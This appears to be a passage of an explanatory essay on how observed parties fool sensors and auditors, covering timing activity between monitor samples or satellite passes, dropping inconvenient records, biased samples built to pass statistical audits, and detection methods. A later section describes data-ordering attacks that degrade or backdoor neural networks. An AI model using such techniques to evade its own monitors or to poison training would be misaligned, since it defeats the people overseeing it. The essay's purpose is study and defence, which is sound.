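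This is scene arrangement with the effect of record selection. The attacker never touches the records, but the satellite's software removes those inconvenient to the attacker from the set R before anyone on the ground can analyse it. A missing image attracts little suspicion because clouds cover about two thirds of the Earth's surface at any time.

### Cost, visibility and evidence

| Sensor | Arrangement | Cost | Visibility to people | Best evidence |
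|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Corner reflectors | Low | Metal corners on the site, bright spots in the image | Simulated echoes added to real radar images |
| Thermal | Heat lamp | About $20 | The lamp is visible but its radiation isn't | Road tests at up to 40 km/h |
| Lidar | Shaped object on a roof or road | A 3D print | Visible, but may pass for cargo or an ordinary obstacle | Printed object recorded by real sensors, crashes simulated |
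| Multispectral | Painted ground | Very high | Can blend in with its surroundings | Patterns added to archived images |

The evidence is strongest at short range. In the fastest road test, the heat lamp was 50 metres away when the car set off, and the lidar studies also concern vehicles on roads. For radar and multispectral images, which matter most for satellites, all the results come from tests on a computer. The trials of printed patterns showed that effects found this way can shrink or disappear outdoors, though the causes would differ. With radar, for example, the problem might be a reflector facing the wrong way rather than fading ink.

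Unlike a printed roof pattern, a reflector can be small and still show up from far away, but it also draws attention to the truck the depot owner wants to hide. A reflector's brightness would help if he wanted an empty yard to look full, though neither Zhang and colleagues nor Lemeire and colleagues tested reflectors as decoys.

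## How can the observed party exploit when and where sensors look?

If the depot owner knows that a satellite passes at 10:30 every morning, he can keep the yard empty until 10:35, and may not need a tarpaulin, a printed pattern or a metal reflector. Every photograph then accurately shows an empty yard, and truck-counting software correctly finds none, but it would be wrong to conclude that no trucks use the yard.

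This is observation gaming. Besides knowing when and where the sensor looks, the owner has to be able to change his behaviour in time.

### What a schedule can hide

Suppose a town must keep its average pollution below 12 units, and a monitor runs every sixth day. The local factories hold pollution to 10 on sampled days and let it rise to 13 on the other five. The recorded mean is 10, but the true mean is

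(1 × 10 + 5 × 13) / 6 = 12.5,

so the town breaks the limit while its accurate monitor shows it well inside. In general, if the monitor runs on a share k of days and pollution is higher by g on the others, the recorded mean is too low by (1 − k)g. Here that is 5/6 × 3 = 2.5.

Collecting more years of data on the same schedule wouldn't help, because the recorded mean would converge on 10. Sampling more often would reduce the error. If the monitor ran every third day, the error would shrink to 2, and the factories would have to cut back twice as often to cause it.

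### The US air-monitoring calendar

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) studied a real schedule of this kind. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses monitors to judge whether each county's air meets national limits on particles. Most of these monitors collect particles on a filter, which staff must take to a laboratory. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site costs about $41,000 a year to run daily and $21,000 to run every sixth day. It therefore lets many monitors run every sixth day, and it publishes the dates for the coming year. Between 2001 and 2013, 42% of particle monitors followed this schedule. Local governments have a strong incentive to meet the limits, because a county that fails faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal money for highways.

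To see what happened on the other five days, Zou used MODIS, an instrument on NASA's Terra satellite, which passes at about 10:30 each morning. MODIS measures how much the particles in the air weaken sunlight, and Zou used its readings for squares of ten by ten kilometres. This is a rough substitute for a ground monitor, which averages 24 hours of air at a single point. But it is equally rough on monitored and unmonitored days, and Zou needed only the difference between them:

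log(aerosol) = β × (1 on unmonitored days, 0 on monitored days) + controls + error

Aerosol means the particles that the satellite detects, and β is approximately the proportional gap between the two kinds of day. Controlling for the season, the day of the week, the site and the weather made almost no difference. This is reassuring but unsurprising, because few other things follow a six-day cycle. Six and seven also have no common factor, so the monitored days fall equally often on every day of the week.

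Across 1,193 sites, the air held 1.6% more aerosol on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Aerosol levels were similar on the five unmonitored days and fell sharply only on the monitored day.

An average gap of 1.6% makes the recorded mean only about 1.3% too low, far less than in the invented town. But the gap was over 7% when a county's fine particles had exceeded 15 micrograms per cubic metre in the previous month, and Zou found no gap when they had been far below that level. The annual limit at the time was 15, so the gap appeared where it would most help a county meet the limit. If a 7% gap lasted all year and affected the ground readings equally, a county with a true mean of 15.8 would record 14.9 and pass.

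### Testing other explanations

If the gap exists because people respond to the monitors, it should disappear where nobody has a reason to respond. The EPA's calendar applies nationwide, so Zou could calculate the same gap at sites whose monitors ran more often and at sites where the monitor had been removed. The ranges below come from the standard errors Zou reports.

| Sites | Extra aerosol on unmonitored days | 95% range |
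|---|---|---|
| Monitored every sixth day | 1.6% | 0.9% to 2.3% |
| Monitored every third day | 0.3% | −0.1% to 0.7% |
| Monitored every day | 0.2% | −1.3% to 1.8% |
| Later retired, before retirement | 2.1% | 0.7% to 3.5% |
| The same sites, after retirement | −0.1% | −1.3% to 1.1% |

For sites monitored every third day, "unmonitored" refers to their own schedule. For the others, it refers to the six-day calendar.

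Zou treats the sites with daily monitoring as an important check, but they are weak evidence because their range includes 1.6%. The 490 sites with retired monitors are more convincing, because the gap existed while the monitor ran and disappeared after it was gone, although the place and the calendar stayed the same. Pollution had been rising at these sites before the monitors were retired, so the retirements weren't random. But pollution had risen in much the same way around monitors that stayed open in the same states, and the gap remained there. Zou also found no gap around more than 800 monitors for hazardous pollutants. Most of these follow the six-day calendar, but their readings aren't subject to a regulatory limit.

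After a monitor was retired, pollution rose by about 2% on the dates it would have sampled and hardly changed on other dates. This suggests that people had been cutting back on monitored days rather than moving their pollution to unmonitored ones. In the invented town, 13 would then be the normal level, and 10 would be a temporary reduction on monitored days.

### City warnings

Local governments can lawfully reduce pollution on a particular day. When they expect bad air, they can declare an "Action Day" and ask residents to drive less and save energy. Officials have some discretion over these warnings and issue them at a wide range of forecast pollution levels. Zou examined warnings in 346 areas between 2004 and 2013. A new warning was 0.108 percentage points more likely to start on a monitored day, a relative increase of about 10%, since the chance on any day is only about 1%. Zou also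 found that traffic fell by 1.5% to 3% when a warning was in force.

This is the most direct evidence that somebody consulted the schedule, but few warnings were affected. Zou estimates that the schedule influenced about 100 of 6,232 warnings. A chart note gives the total as 14,945, which might raise the estimate to 250. Either way, the 171 metropolitan areas issued an average of fewer than two extra warnings each in ten years. That is far too few to produce a nationwide gap, so most of the gap must have another cause.

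### Who cut back?

The satellite measures the air over an area and can't identify who polluted it. Zou suspects that local governments coordinated some of the reductions, because factories in a town with many polluters would find it hard to organise a joint cut themselves. Local air agencies also see the previous month's readings, which predict the gap so well, while factories usually don't. The argument is reasonable, but Zou has no record of an official asking a factory to cut back.

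The evidence on industry is also indirect. Counties with the largest gaps were more likely to have many jobs in wood products or mining. Wood plants run at about 60% of capacity, so they could shift production between days, whereas coal power plants often run around the clock. But Zou tested 34 industries, and at the usual 5% level one or two would stand out by chance. The wood products result held up in many versions of the analysis, so chance is a less likely explanation for it.

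Zou showed that the air was cleaner on monitored days, and lower emissions from firms are only one possible reason. Others have described the findings too confidently, including Alan Krupnick of Resources for the Future, a US research institute, who writes that Zou has shown that firms emit less on those days.

### A car that recognised its test

There is no such doubt about how the behaviour changed in the Volkswagen case, because software in the cars controlled it. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed software in some diesel cars that detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. The EPA issued its first notice of violation on 18 September 2015. The notice covered about 482,000 cars, according to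 Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015).

The laboratory's instruments measured the exhaust correctly, and nobody changed the results. Volkswagen's cheating software was in the car, so in the earlier notation it belonged to the world w and not to the analysis f. The software detected tests while they were happening, so Volkswagen didn't need to know the dates in advance, and keeping them secret wouldn't have helped. The regulator needed a measurement that the software couldn't distinguish from ordinary driving.

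### Working between satellite passes

India's nuclear tests of May 1998 are the best-known case of timing work to hide it from satellites. In late 1995, US analysts saw test preparations at the Pokhran site in satellite images. The US ambassador showed some of the images to the Indian government, which called off the test. *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021) describes how India hid its preparations in 1998. In an example of observation gaming, crews worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its old parking spot by dawn, so that the site looked the same in each day's images. They also used scene arrangement, hiding the shafts under camouflage netting and covering cables with sand and plants.

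The crews could also have worked around individual satellite passes, since anyone who knows a satellite's orbit can calculate when it will be overhead (The Week, 2018). The trade magazine Geospatial World reports that the satellites photographed Pokhran only once every 6 to 24 hours and that Indian scientists knew the schedule. In *India able to evade satellites*, Diamond (1998) cites R.R. Subramanian, a physicist at a defence institute in New Delhi, as saying that hiding the work was merely a matter of choosing the hours when the satellites were looking elsewhere, but Diamond doesn't say how Subramanian knew this.

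The official US account is less specific. Retired admiral David Jeremiah, who led the review, credited India with "effective denial activity" at a press conference whose transcript the Federation of American Scientists (1998) published. He didn't mention the timing of satellite passes, though he said secrecy rules kept him from discussing many of his recommendations. Clark repeats a report that India staged missile preparations on its east coast to draw the satellites away, but Jeremiah gave that story little credence. The evidence that India worked at night is therefore stronger than the evidence that it timed the work around particular passes.

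The US also missed the preparations because too few people were examining the images. Jeremiah said that only one analyst regularly covered the subject and that a great deal of imagery went unseen. When his team put ten analysts on the images for five days, they could begin to piece together signs of a test. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, likewise concludes that the images could have given early warning if somebody had analysed them in time. Software that examines every image would help with the shortage of analysts, but not with the hours when no satellite was taking pictures.

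### Has denser coverage closed the gaps?

To work unseen, the observed party has to finish the activity and tidy up within the longest gap between observations. A crew at Pokhran with six hours between photographs could move a crane and put it back, but it couldn't if they were taken every ten minutes.

Some satellites now observe the same region many times a day, and crop fires in northern India show how much difference this makes. Farmers there burn the stubble after the rice harvest, which adds to the smog in Delhi. According to Deccan Herald's *Punjab Haryana farmers change stubble burning time window to avoid satellite detection*, the official count of fires relies on satellites that pass between 10:30 a.m. and 1:30 p.m. The Indian environmental organisation iFOREST used a geostationary satellite that records the region every 15 minutes, and found that the share of large fires in Punjab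 that happened after 3 p.m. rose from 3% in 2021 to more than 90% in 2024 and 2025. NASA's *New timing for stubble burning in India* describes a similar result from a South Korean satellite that collects data every ten minutes, with most fires now happening between 4 and 6 p.m.

The official count of stubble fires has fallen by over 90% since 2021. The Tribune's *Satellites miss majority of stubble fires Delhi air pollution underestimated* reports a much smaller fall in the area burnt in Punjab, from 31,447 square kilometres in 2022 to about 20,000 in 2025, or about 36%. Burning between satellite passes hides the flames, but the field stays black after the fire is out, so a later pass can still record it.

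The farmers' motive is less certain than the change in timing. Mehul Pandya of India's space agency told Shaastra (*No smoke without fire*) that the burning period had narrowed "to evade detection", but satellite data can't show why farmers burn when they do. The Week's *Satellites missing most farm fires in Punjab Haryana* (2025) reports that most large fires in neighbouring Haryana have come after 3 p.m. since 2019, so farmers there either adapted earlier or had another reason to burn late. Still, Punjab's jump from 3% to over 90% in the share of large fires after 3 p.m. within three years is hard to explain unless farmers were avoiding the satellites.

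The South Korean satellite was launched in 2018, so frequent data existed for years while the official count missed fires. By the end of 2025, the more frequent coverage had exposed the undercount, but the government's figures still undercounted fires. Researchers at the space agency recommend combining both kinds of satellite, according to The Tribune's *Farmers shift stubble burning time to dodge satellite tracking*.

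Frequent coverage of this kind helps much less with the depot. A geostationary satellite stays above one spot on the equator at an altitude of about 36,000 kilometres, roughly 50 times Terra's. A camera with 0.3-metre pixels at Terra's altitude would have 15-metre pixels at that height, so a truck would fill one pixel at most. Sharp images still come from satellites in low orbits, which pass overhead only briefly and at times that anyone can calculate. Launching more of these satellites shortens the gaps between passes, but ordinary cameras also need daylight and a clear sky. It is harder to measure how many trucks are missed than how many fires are, because a truck that has left leaves nothing like a burnt field to check the count against.

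### Choosing where the sensor stands

Siting can mislead in the same way as timing. Suppose a county has six districts of equal size, with pollution of 10 in one and 13 in each of the other five, and its only monitor is in the cleanest district. The recorded mean is again 10, while the true mean is 12.5. Running the monitor every day, or on secret dates, would not correct the error. But the polluters can't arrange this by themselves, because they would need influence over where the monitor goes.

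In the US, state and local authorities influence where air monitors go, and the network is sparse enough for placement to matter. Krupnick reports that in 2015 only 651 of about 3,100 counties had any monitor for fine particles, and almost half of those had just one. Using satellite data, he and Daniel Sullivan found 54 counties that appeared to exceed the limit but that the network had not identified. About 25 million people lived in the affected areas. This shows that the monitors miss pollution, but a sparse network would miss some even if the authorities had placed every monitor in good faith.

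Other research looks for signs that regulators deliberately place monitors away from pollution. *Discrimination in Ambient Air Pollution Monitoring* (Grainger and Schreiber, 2019) cites earlier evidence that local regulators avoid pollution hotspots when they site monitors. CESifo's *Corbett A. Grainger* adds that regulators tend to choose relatively clean places when federal oversight is limited. This link to oversight suggests a deliberate choice, because practical reasons for choosing a clean site, such as cheap land or easy access, shouldn't depend on it.

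A monitor may also stand just outside a hotspot for innocent reasons. Under federal rules, these monitors shouldn't be right next to a single dominant source of pollution. Krupnick thinks some authorities may well have been tempted to game the system, but concedes that statistical research "cannot illuminate motive".

Satellite data is also weaker evidence about siting than about timing. A researcher quoted in Undark's *States may seek to hide air pollution from EPA, experts suggest* (2022) calls satellite estimates of ground-level pollution "informed guesses". If an estimate is wrong by the same proportion every day, the error cancels out when Zou compares one place on different days, but not when somebody compares a monitored district with an unmonitored one. Researchers also calibrate the estimates against the ground monitors, so if regulators have kept those monitors away from the dirtiest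 places, the estimates are least tested there.

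## How can a selection of true records give a false picture?

Data from a fairly placed monitor that is scheduled to run every day can still mislead if the operator leaves out the worst days. Nobody has to change the scene or time their pollution. Every remaining record is authentic and could carry a valid signature, but the set R that reaches the analyst no longer represents the period it should cover.

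Leaving out a few true records can give a false picture. Suppose a town's average pollution over 100 days must stay below 15, and pollution is 12 on 80 of those days and 30 on the other 20. The true average is 15.6. If the operator drops five of the days at 30, the remaining 95 days average 14.8 and the town passes.

### Monitors that stop on bad days

In September 2013, two of the three lanes leading from Fort Lee, New Jersey, to the George Washington Bridge closed for five days. The closure was political revenge, though the official reason was a traffic study. An air monitor on a firehouse roof in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing from 6 to 18 September, its longest gap in the decade since its installation. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction, but the timing raised suspicions that somebody had switched the monitor off to hide the effect of the traffic jams. The gap began three days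 before the lanes closed, which counts somewhat against this.

Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, don't explain that incident but ask whether monitors tend to stop when operators expect bad air. Zou also wrote the study of pollution on unmonitored days. The state and local governments that face penalties for dirty air also run the monitors. A monitor can typically miss up to 25% of its scheduled data each quarter, and the EPA ignores the missing days, in effect assuming they were like the others. In many states, the agency that runs the monitors also forecasts pollution, so it has advance warning of bad days.

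Mu and colleagues first test a single monitor. They use public pollution alerts as a sign of what the local government expected, and compare the monitor's capture rate, the share of scheduled days with a reading, near alerts and away from them:

T = capture rate within 3 days of an alert − capture rate 11 to 30 days before or after it

The Jersey City monitor normally captured data on 88% of days. Around 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014, the test statistic T was −10.1 percentage points, and on the day of the alert the capture rate fell by about 28 points. To see whether chance could explain this, the alerts were replaced with 21 random dates and T was recalculated, 5,000 times. Only 1.4% of the random sets gave a value as extreme (p = 0.014).

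Across 1,359 monitors in 167 counties, the same test flagged 159, or 11.7%, at the usual threshold of p ≤ 0.05. Chance alone would flag about 68. The excess came from monitors that recorded less around alerts. But with so many tests, a large part of the 159 could still be false alarms.

Mu and colleagues control for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged monitors. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

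k-th smallest p-value ≤ 0.05 × k/1,359.

The stricter test keeps the k monitors with the smallest p-values, and on average no more than 5% of those kept should be there by chance. About 5.2% of the monitors passed, or roughly 71, which puts the cut-off near p = 0.0026. The Jersey City monitor, which inspired the study, doesn't pass.

The last part of the framework concerns the locations of the 159 flagged monitors, about 60% of which are in fourteen metropolitan areas. The test flagged 23 of 86 monitors in Phoenix but only 1 of 29 in Chicago. Since the test does not use location, the clusters suggest a common cause, such as the practice of a state or local agency. Monitors in counties that had broken a federal limit were also 64% more likely to be flagged than monitors in other counties of the same state, which fits the incentive to avoid penalties.

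EPA officials offered the innocent explanation that agencies take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for an approaching pollution episode. Mu and colleagues reply that this maintenance made the monitors miss the peaks it was meant to prepare for. Their reply is a good argument that the practice is harmful, but not that anyone intended the harm. To check whether storms were disabling the equipment, they also trained several models to predict missing days from the weather, and none did better than always guessing "not missing".

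The bias exists whatever the motive. Mu and colleagues estimated fine-particle levels on missing days from other monitors within 20 miles, giving more weight to the nearest. At flagged monitors, about 23% of the missing days would have exceeded 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the level of the annual limit, and very high values were more common than on recorded days. At the other monitors, missing and recorded days had similar levels. Neighbouring monitors gave estimates for only 38.6% of the missing days, but a model that uses satellite data covered all of them and showed the same pattern.

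Regulators can also remove true readings openly and lawfully. According to KQED's *In Detroit a magic wand makes dirty air look clean*, Detroit met the federal ozone standard in 2023 after regulators left out two of its highest-ozone days, which they attributed to wildfire smoke. The remaining readings may give a fair picture of how well Detroit controls its own pollution, but not of what people there breathed.

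### A sample that looks representative

A party that only has to supply a sample of its records can omit some without leaving the gap in dates that a switched-off monitor would. It can also choose a sample that both looks normal and supports its claim.

*Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) uses an invented lender to show how a selection of true records can mislead. Applicants' incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The lender approves group A applicants who earn more than 0.5 and group B applicants who earn more than 0.3, so it approves 50% of group A and 70% of group B. It wants to publish 200 of its 1,000 real decisions as evidence that it treats the groups equally.

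The easy way to make the approval rates match is to pick 60 approved and 40 refused people at random from each of the two groups. But the incomes in the sample may look odd to an auditor who knows what applicants usually earn. Fukuchi and colleagues' method therefore takes, among all selections with the right number in each category, the one with the smallest Wasserstein distance from the full data. This is the least total distance that the records would have to move to turn one collection into the other. A standard algorithm finds this selection within seconds for a few thousand records.

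They tested the result against an auditor who has incomes for 200 other applicants, but not the lender's decisions about them. The auditor uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the largest difference between two cumulative distributions:

D = max over x of |share of the sample below x − share of the reference group below x|

The auditor ran the test on all incomes together and on each group separately, with a 5% false-alarm rate. Over 100 repetitions, each version rejected the dishonest sample about 5% of the time, no more often than it would reject an honest one. Testing the groups separately caught the easy method more often.

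The sample passes because the method makes the distortion as small as possible and the samples are too small for the test to detect it. Only half of group A earns more than 0.5, but the lender needs 60% of its group A sample to be approvals. No selection can avoid this shift, so D must be about 0.1 in that group. With 100 people on each side, the test detects a difference only when D reaches about 0.19. With 1,000 on each side, the threshold would be about 0.06, and the test should catch the lender.

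It also worked on real data. ProPublica found that COMPAS, a program that scored Florida defendants on their risk of reoffending, tended to give black defendants higher scores than white ones. Fukuchi and colleagues selected 2,000 records out of 4,000 so that the two groups had similar scores. The best such selection was indistinguishable from an honest random one when measured by Wasserstein distance from 1,278 records held back for the auditor. Tests on 48,842 income records gave similar results.

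Fukuchi and colleagues' proof covers only the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, and their auditors never compare the decisions themselves, so their conclusion that a realistic auditor would find the fraud even harder to detect than their idealised one is too strong. In the invented example, an auditor could compare applicants with the same income in the published sample. He would see that, at incomes between 0.3 and 0.5, the lender approved everyone in group B and refused everyone in group A. An auditor who picked 200 applicants at random himself and obtained the decisions on them would also find a statistically significant gap about five times in six.

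The study didn't use sensor data, but its method would also work on it. A depot owner who has to supply 200 of 1,000 camera images could choose ones with few trucks while keeping the usual mix of hours, seasons and weather. An inspector who knows only how often it rains would find nothing wrong with the images.

### Choosing where a trend starts and ends

A claim about change leaves the most room for selection because it needs only two records. In Ann Arbor, Michigan, the temperature averaged 58°F on one 18 August and 66°F on one 15 March. Somebody could use these two true figures to argue that summers there are colder than winters.

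Nagafuchi, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *MithraDetective*, present a program that catches such claims, using a measure that Asudeh and colleagues published the same year. The user states which start points and which end points would be reasonable. The program then calculates the claim's support:

support = pairs of start and end points that agree with the claim / all possible pairs

Suppose a depot's camera counted 10, 12, 14 and 20 trucks on four days in January, and 16, 18, 19 and 24 on four days in June. The owner reports that traffic fell by a fifth, from 20 to 16. There are 16 ways to pair a January day with a June day, and traffic fell in only three of them, from 20 to 16, 18 or 19. The claim that traffic fell therefore has a support of 3/16, or 0.19, while the claim that it rose has a support of 0.81.

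Using hourly temperatures in Detroit from one winter and the following summer, the program gave the claim that summers are colder than winters a support of 0.001. Those two seasons contain nearly five million pairs of hours, so someone could still pick a few thousand true examples to back this false claim. The program can also suggest a better claim, in this case that winter was 12.5 to 50.9 degrees colder, which held for at least 90% of the pairs.

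A low score is good evidence of cherry-picking, but a middling one is hard to interpret. If a real trend is small compared with the daily ups and downs, as with global warming over a few years, almost as many pairs will show a fall as a rise, and a true claim may score only slightly above 0.5.

The measure is also reliable only when the program has the full data. If the depot owner supplies only the January counts of 14 and 20 and the June counts of 16, 18 and 19, the support for his claim rises from 0.19 to 0.5. If he also withholds the 14, it rises to 1. The program can detect when a supplier quotes two unrepresentative records from a complete set, but not when he removes records before handing over the set.

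### The order of training data

Selection can also affect software that is still learning. Suppose the company that counts trucks trains its detector on images from a storage system. Someone who controls that system may be able to damage the detector by changing the order in which the images are delivered, without removing any.

The order of training images matters because a network adjusts its numbers after each small batch. For example, a toy model could be a single number that starts at 0.5 and moves halfway towards each record. If the first record is 0 and the second is 1, the model moves to 0.25 and then to 0.625. If the order is reversed, it moves to 0.75 and then to 0.375. In both cases, the later record has more influence.

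With random order, such effects tend to cancel out. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, prevented this by sorting the data by how badly a model did on each item. They didn't need access to the target model, because a smaller substitute trained alongside it gave good enough estimates. One version of the attack changed only the order of the batches, and the other regrouped individual items into new batches. The table shows each model's best test accuracy with batches of 32.

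| Order of the data | CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of image) | CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of image) | AG News (news articles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91% | 76% | 91% |
| Batches reordered | 78–80% | 51–54% | 90–92% |
| Items regrouped | 26–31% | 18–31% | 57–89% |

The regrouped image models reached these low figures only during the first pass through the data, while the attacker was still collecting it. After that, they did little better than guessing.

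Drawing new random batches for every pass is a simple remedy for batch reordering. When the training program did this, reordering lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on CIFAR-100. Regrouping the records still worked, because it replaces the random batches themselves.

Shumailov and colleagues also planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appears. They chose ordinary images whose combined effect on the model resembled that of images with the pattern. With white-box access, a pattern spread over the whole image produced the chosen answer 91% of the time at best, compared with more than 99% when they trained on images that contained the pattern. Without that access, the figure ranged from 49% to 68%, and a plainer pattern barely worked. The backdoors required repeating some images and leaving others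 out, so they involved selecting records as well as reordering them, although the paper's summary describes the attacks as changing only the order.

Later work supports the basic finding and narrows it. *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) gives a theoretical reason why regrouping slows training. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) arranged only a short stretch at the start of the training data and left the examples and labels unchanged. By the fifth pass through the data, accuracy was below normal for all four lengths of that stretch tested.

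Spoiling a model seems to be much easier than steering it to an exact result. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) considers an attacker who wants training to end at one particular set of internal numbers. The researchers checked whether a training step on each item in the data would bring the model closer to that set, and concluded that reordering real data was unlikely to succeed. A backdoor is a less demanding goal because many models can contain the same one.

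*The Order Is The Message* (2026) suggests that random order is not always the safe choice. On one task, models trained in two fixed orders reached 99.5% accuracy on new examples, while random order gave 0.30% with the same data and computing power. A third fixed order prevented learning. The paper warns that existing audits of training data would miss such an influence, because every example is legitimate and the overall mix is unchanged.

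An audit could also check the order of the training data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes deriving a random order from the dataset itself, so that changing one bit of the data gives a completely different order. The developer saves copies of the model during training, and a statistical test checks whether they fit the required order. The test can show only whether an item came up in the right segment of training, not its exact place within that segment.

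### When silence counts as bad news

An economic argument suggests that withholding records should be self-defeating. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981, about a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove it or say nothing, but can't lie.

Suppose ten factories have pollution levels from 1 to 10. Each can show the regulator a true reading or stay silent, and the regulator assumes that a silent factory has the average level of all the silent ones. If nobody reports, that average is 5.5, so factories 1 to 5 gain by reporting. The average of the rest is then 8, so factories 6 and 7 gain by reporting too. The remaining three average 9, so factory 8 reports, and then factory 9. Only the dirtiest factory is still silent, and the regulator can infer that its level is 10.

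This unravelling depends on several conditions.

- The regulator has to know that the record exists. Suppose one monitor in five really is broken, whatever the pollution. If factories 8, 9 and 10 also keep quiet when their monitors work, the average for a silent factory is about 7.4. Factory 7 still gains by reporting but factory 8 doesn't, so the three dirtiest can hide among the genuine failures.
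- Records have to be hard to fake, or a dirty factory will simply show a clean one.
- Reporting has to be cheap. A factory whose level is only slightly better than the silent average won't pay much to prove it.
- The regulator has to know which way the supplier wants to mislead. A depot owner may want the yard to look empty to an inspector but busy to a bank.
- The regulator has to draw the conclusion and act on it.

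US air monitoring fails mainly on the last condition. The EPA doesn't treat a missing day as a bad day, so an agency that skips one loses nothing. Mu and colleagues capture this in a model in which an agency weighs the penalty for missing days against the cost of recording and the penalty for violations. In the model, an agency reports every day only if

penalty for the first missing day ≥ cost of recording a day + penalty for the last violation.

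If the agency can leave up to 25% of days unreported without penalty, the left side is close to zero. The agency then reports its clean days first, and reports violations only if it would otherwise have too many gaps. The published sample of loan decisions fails the first condition because the auditor never learns which of the other 800 decisions to ask about.

The US Acid Rain Program, which makes power plants measure their emissions continuously and hold tradeable allowances for them, instead fills missing readings with high values. As Mu and colleagues describe the rule for sulphur dioxide, if a plant captures less than 90% of hourly readings, each missing hour counts as the highest value from the previous 720 hours, or 30 days. If such a plant usually emits 100 kilograms an hour but reached 300 once in the past month, each missing hour counts as 300 and requires three times as many allowances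 as usual. A broken monitor therefore costs the plant money, and plants rarely gain by switching one off on purpose.

Between 2015 and 2019, the plants' monitors captured about 99.4% of readings. The rule probably helped, but automatic monitors in a chimney may also be easier to keep running than air monitors whose filters staff have to collect by hand. The rule also has a small gap, because a plant would still benefit from a missing reading in an hour worse than any in the past 30 days.

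Mu and colleagues suggest a milder version for air monitors, in which the EPA would fill missing days with estimates from neighbouring monitors or satellite data. An agency would then gain little by skipping a day that neighbouring monitors recorded, and an agency whose monitor really broke down wouldn't be penalised with the worst hourly reading of the month.

Filling gaps with the worst value makes sense only when the supplier can prevent the gaps. It would suit the depot owner's own cameras, because he can keep them running and buy a spare, but not satellite images of the depot, because clouds often hide the yard.

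## How can an arranged scene be detected?

Statistical tests can reveal missing or cherry-picked records, but they can't reveal that the scene in a complete set of images was staged. To detect staging, an analyst has to find something in the scene that doesn't fit, such as a radar echo with no visible object or an aircraft with no shadow.

### Why image forensics finds little

Image forensics looks for traces that editing leaves in a file. If somebody pastes an aircraft into a satellite image, its edges may be too sharp, or its noise may differ from the noise around it. But if somebody paints an aircraft on the ground, light from the paint passes through the same lens to the same detector as light from the concrete, so both have the same blur and noise. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, distinguish physical attacks, which act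 before the camera forms the image, from digital attacks, which change the pixels afterwards.

Test sets for satellite forensics concentrate on edited files. *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (Arndt, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) offers 30 authentic images and 30 altered by pasting in copied material or filling in an area with an image generator. A tool could classify all 60 correctly and still miss painted aircraft. The trade site Geoawesome warns that even in edited files, common traces disappear when somebody crops, recompresses or screenshots the image. It recommends also comparing the image with earlier and later ones, data from other sensors and images from independent providers. Those comparisons can also help detect an arranged scene.

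### Comparing different sensors

A cross-sensor check compares data from independent sensors of different kinds to find disagreements. If a camera shows only a plastic tarpaulin at the depot but radar shows a strong echo from the same spot, the tarpaulin is probably covering something metal.

Ordinary errors cause disagreement as well. Suppose the camera software misses 5% of trucks and the radar software misses 10%, independently of each other. For a truck parked in the open, exactly one of them will find it in

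0.05 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 14%

of cases, although nobody is hiding anything. If the two satellites pass hours apart, the truck may also have left in between. Nobody appears to have published detection and false-alarm rates for a check between optical and radar satellites, so the 14% is only an illustration.

To defeat the check, the manipulator has to produce the same wrong answer in both sensors. The depot owner would need a cover that also suppresses the radar echo, and a decoy would need the right echo as well as the right outline. Some single objects can mislead a camera and a lidar together, as an earlier section described.

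Many systems merge the data from their sensors before drawing a single conclusion, which can conceal disagreement between the sensors. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that the contrast flaw they exploited with a heat lamp reduced average precision for pedestrians by up to 50% in detectors that used only the thermal image, and by 45% in models that also used an ordinary photograph. The photograph was unaffected, but adding it barely helped. With a separate detector for each image, an operator could at least have noticed that only one of them found a pedestrian.

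### Consistency over time

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) checks whether an object moves like the kind of thing the software classifies it as. The paper considers an attacker who mounts a screen on the back of a car, showing a pattern that makes a self-driving car behind it classify the car in front as a person. The self-driving car might then brake on a motorway.

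Their program, PercepGuard, ignores the pixels. It takes the sequence of boxes that a tracking program has drawn around the object, each described by four numbers:

bᵢ = (horizontal position, vertical position, height, width) in frame i

The box that a detector draws around a person is usually tall and narrow and stays near the edge of the picture, while the box around a car ahead is wide and often near the centre. PercepGuard uses a neural network, trained on sequences of such boxes, to predict an object's class from its boxes alone. It raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the detector's label.

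On real driving videos, PercepGuard detected up to 99% of attacks with adversarial patterns, with false alarms for at most 5% of unattacked objects. At 5%, a street with 20 tracked objects would produce one false alarm on average. Attackers who know about the check can try to make the boxes tall and narrow, which reduced detection to 85.6%. Man and colleagues then made the check also use the self-driving car's speed and its speed relative to the object, because a "person" who keeps pace with fast traffic is suspicious whatever the shape of the box. This raised detection in simulation back to 99%. In trials with a real screen or projector on a moving vehicle, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be between about 85% and 99%.

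The method needs a moving object that the software has detected. If a roof pattern hides a truck completely, there is no box to examine. For a parked truck, the nearest equivalent is to compare images from different weeks. A decoy that hasn't moved in three months, while the trucks around it come and go, should attract attention. The owner can defeat this check by occasionally towing the decoy to a new spot.

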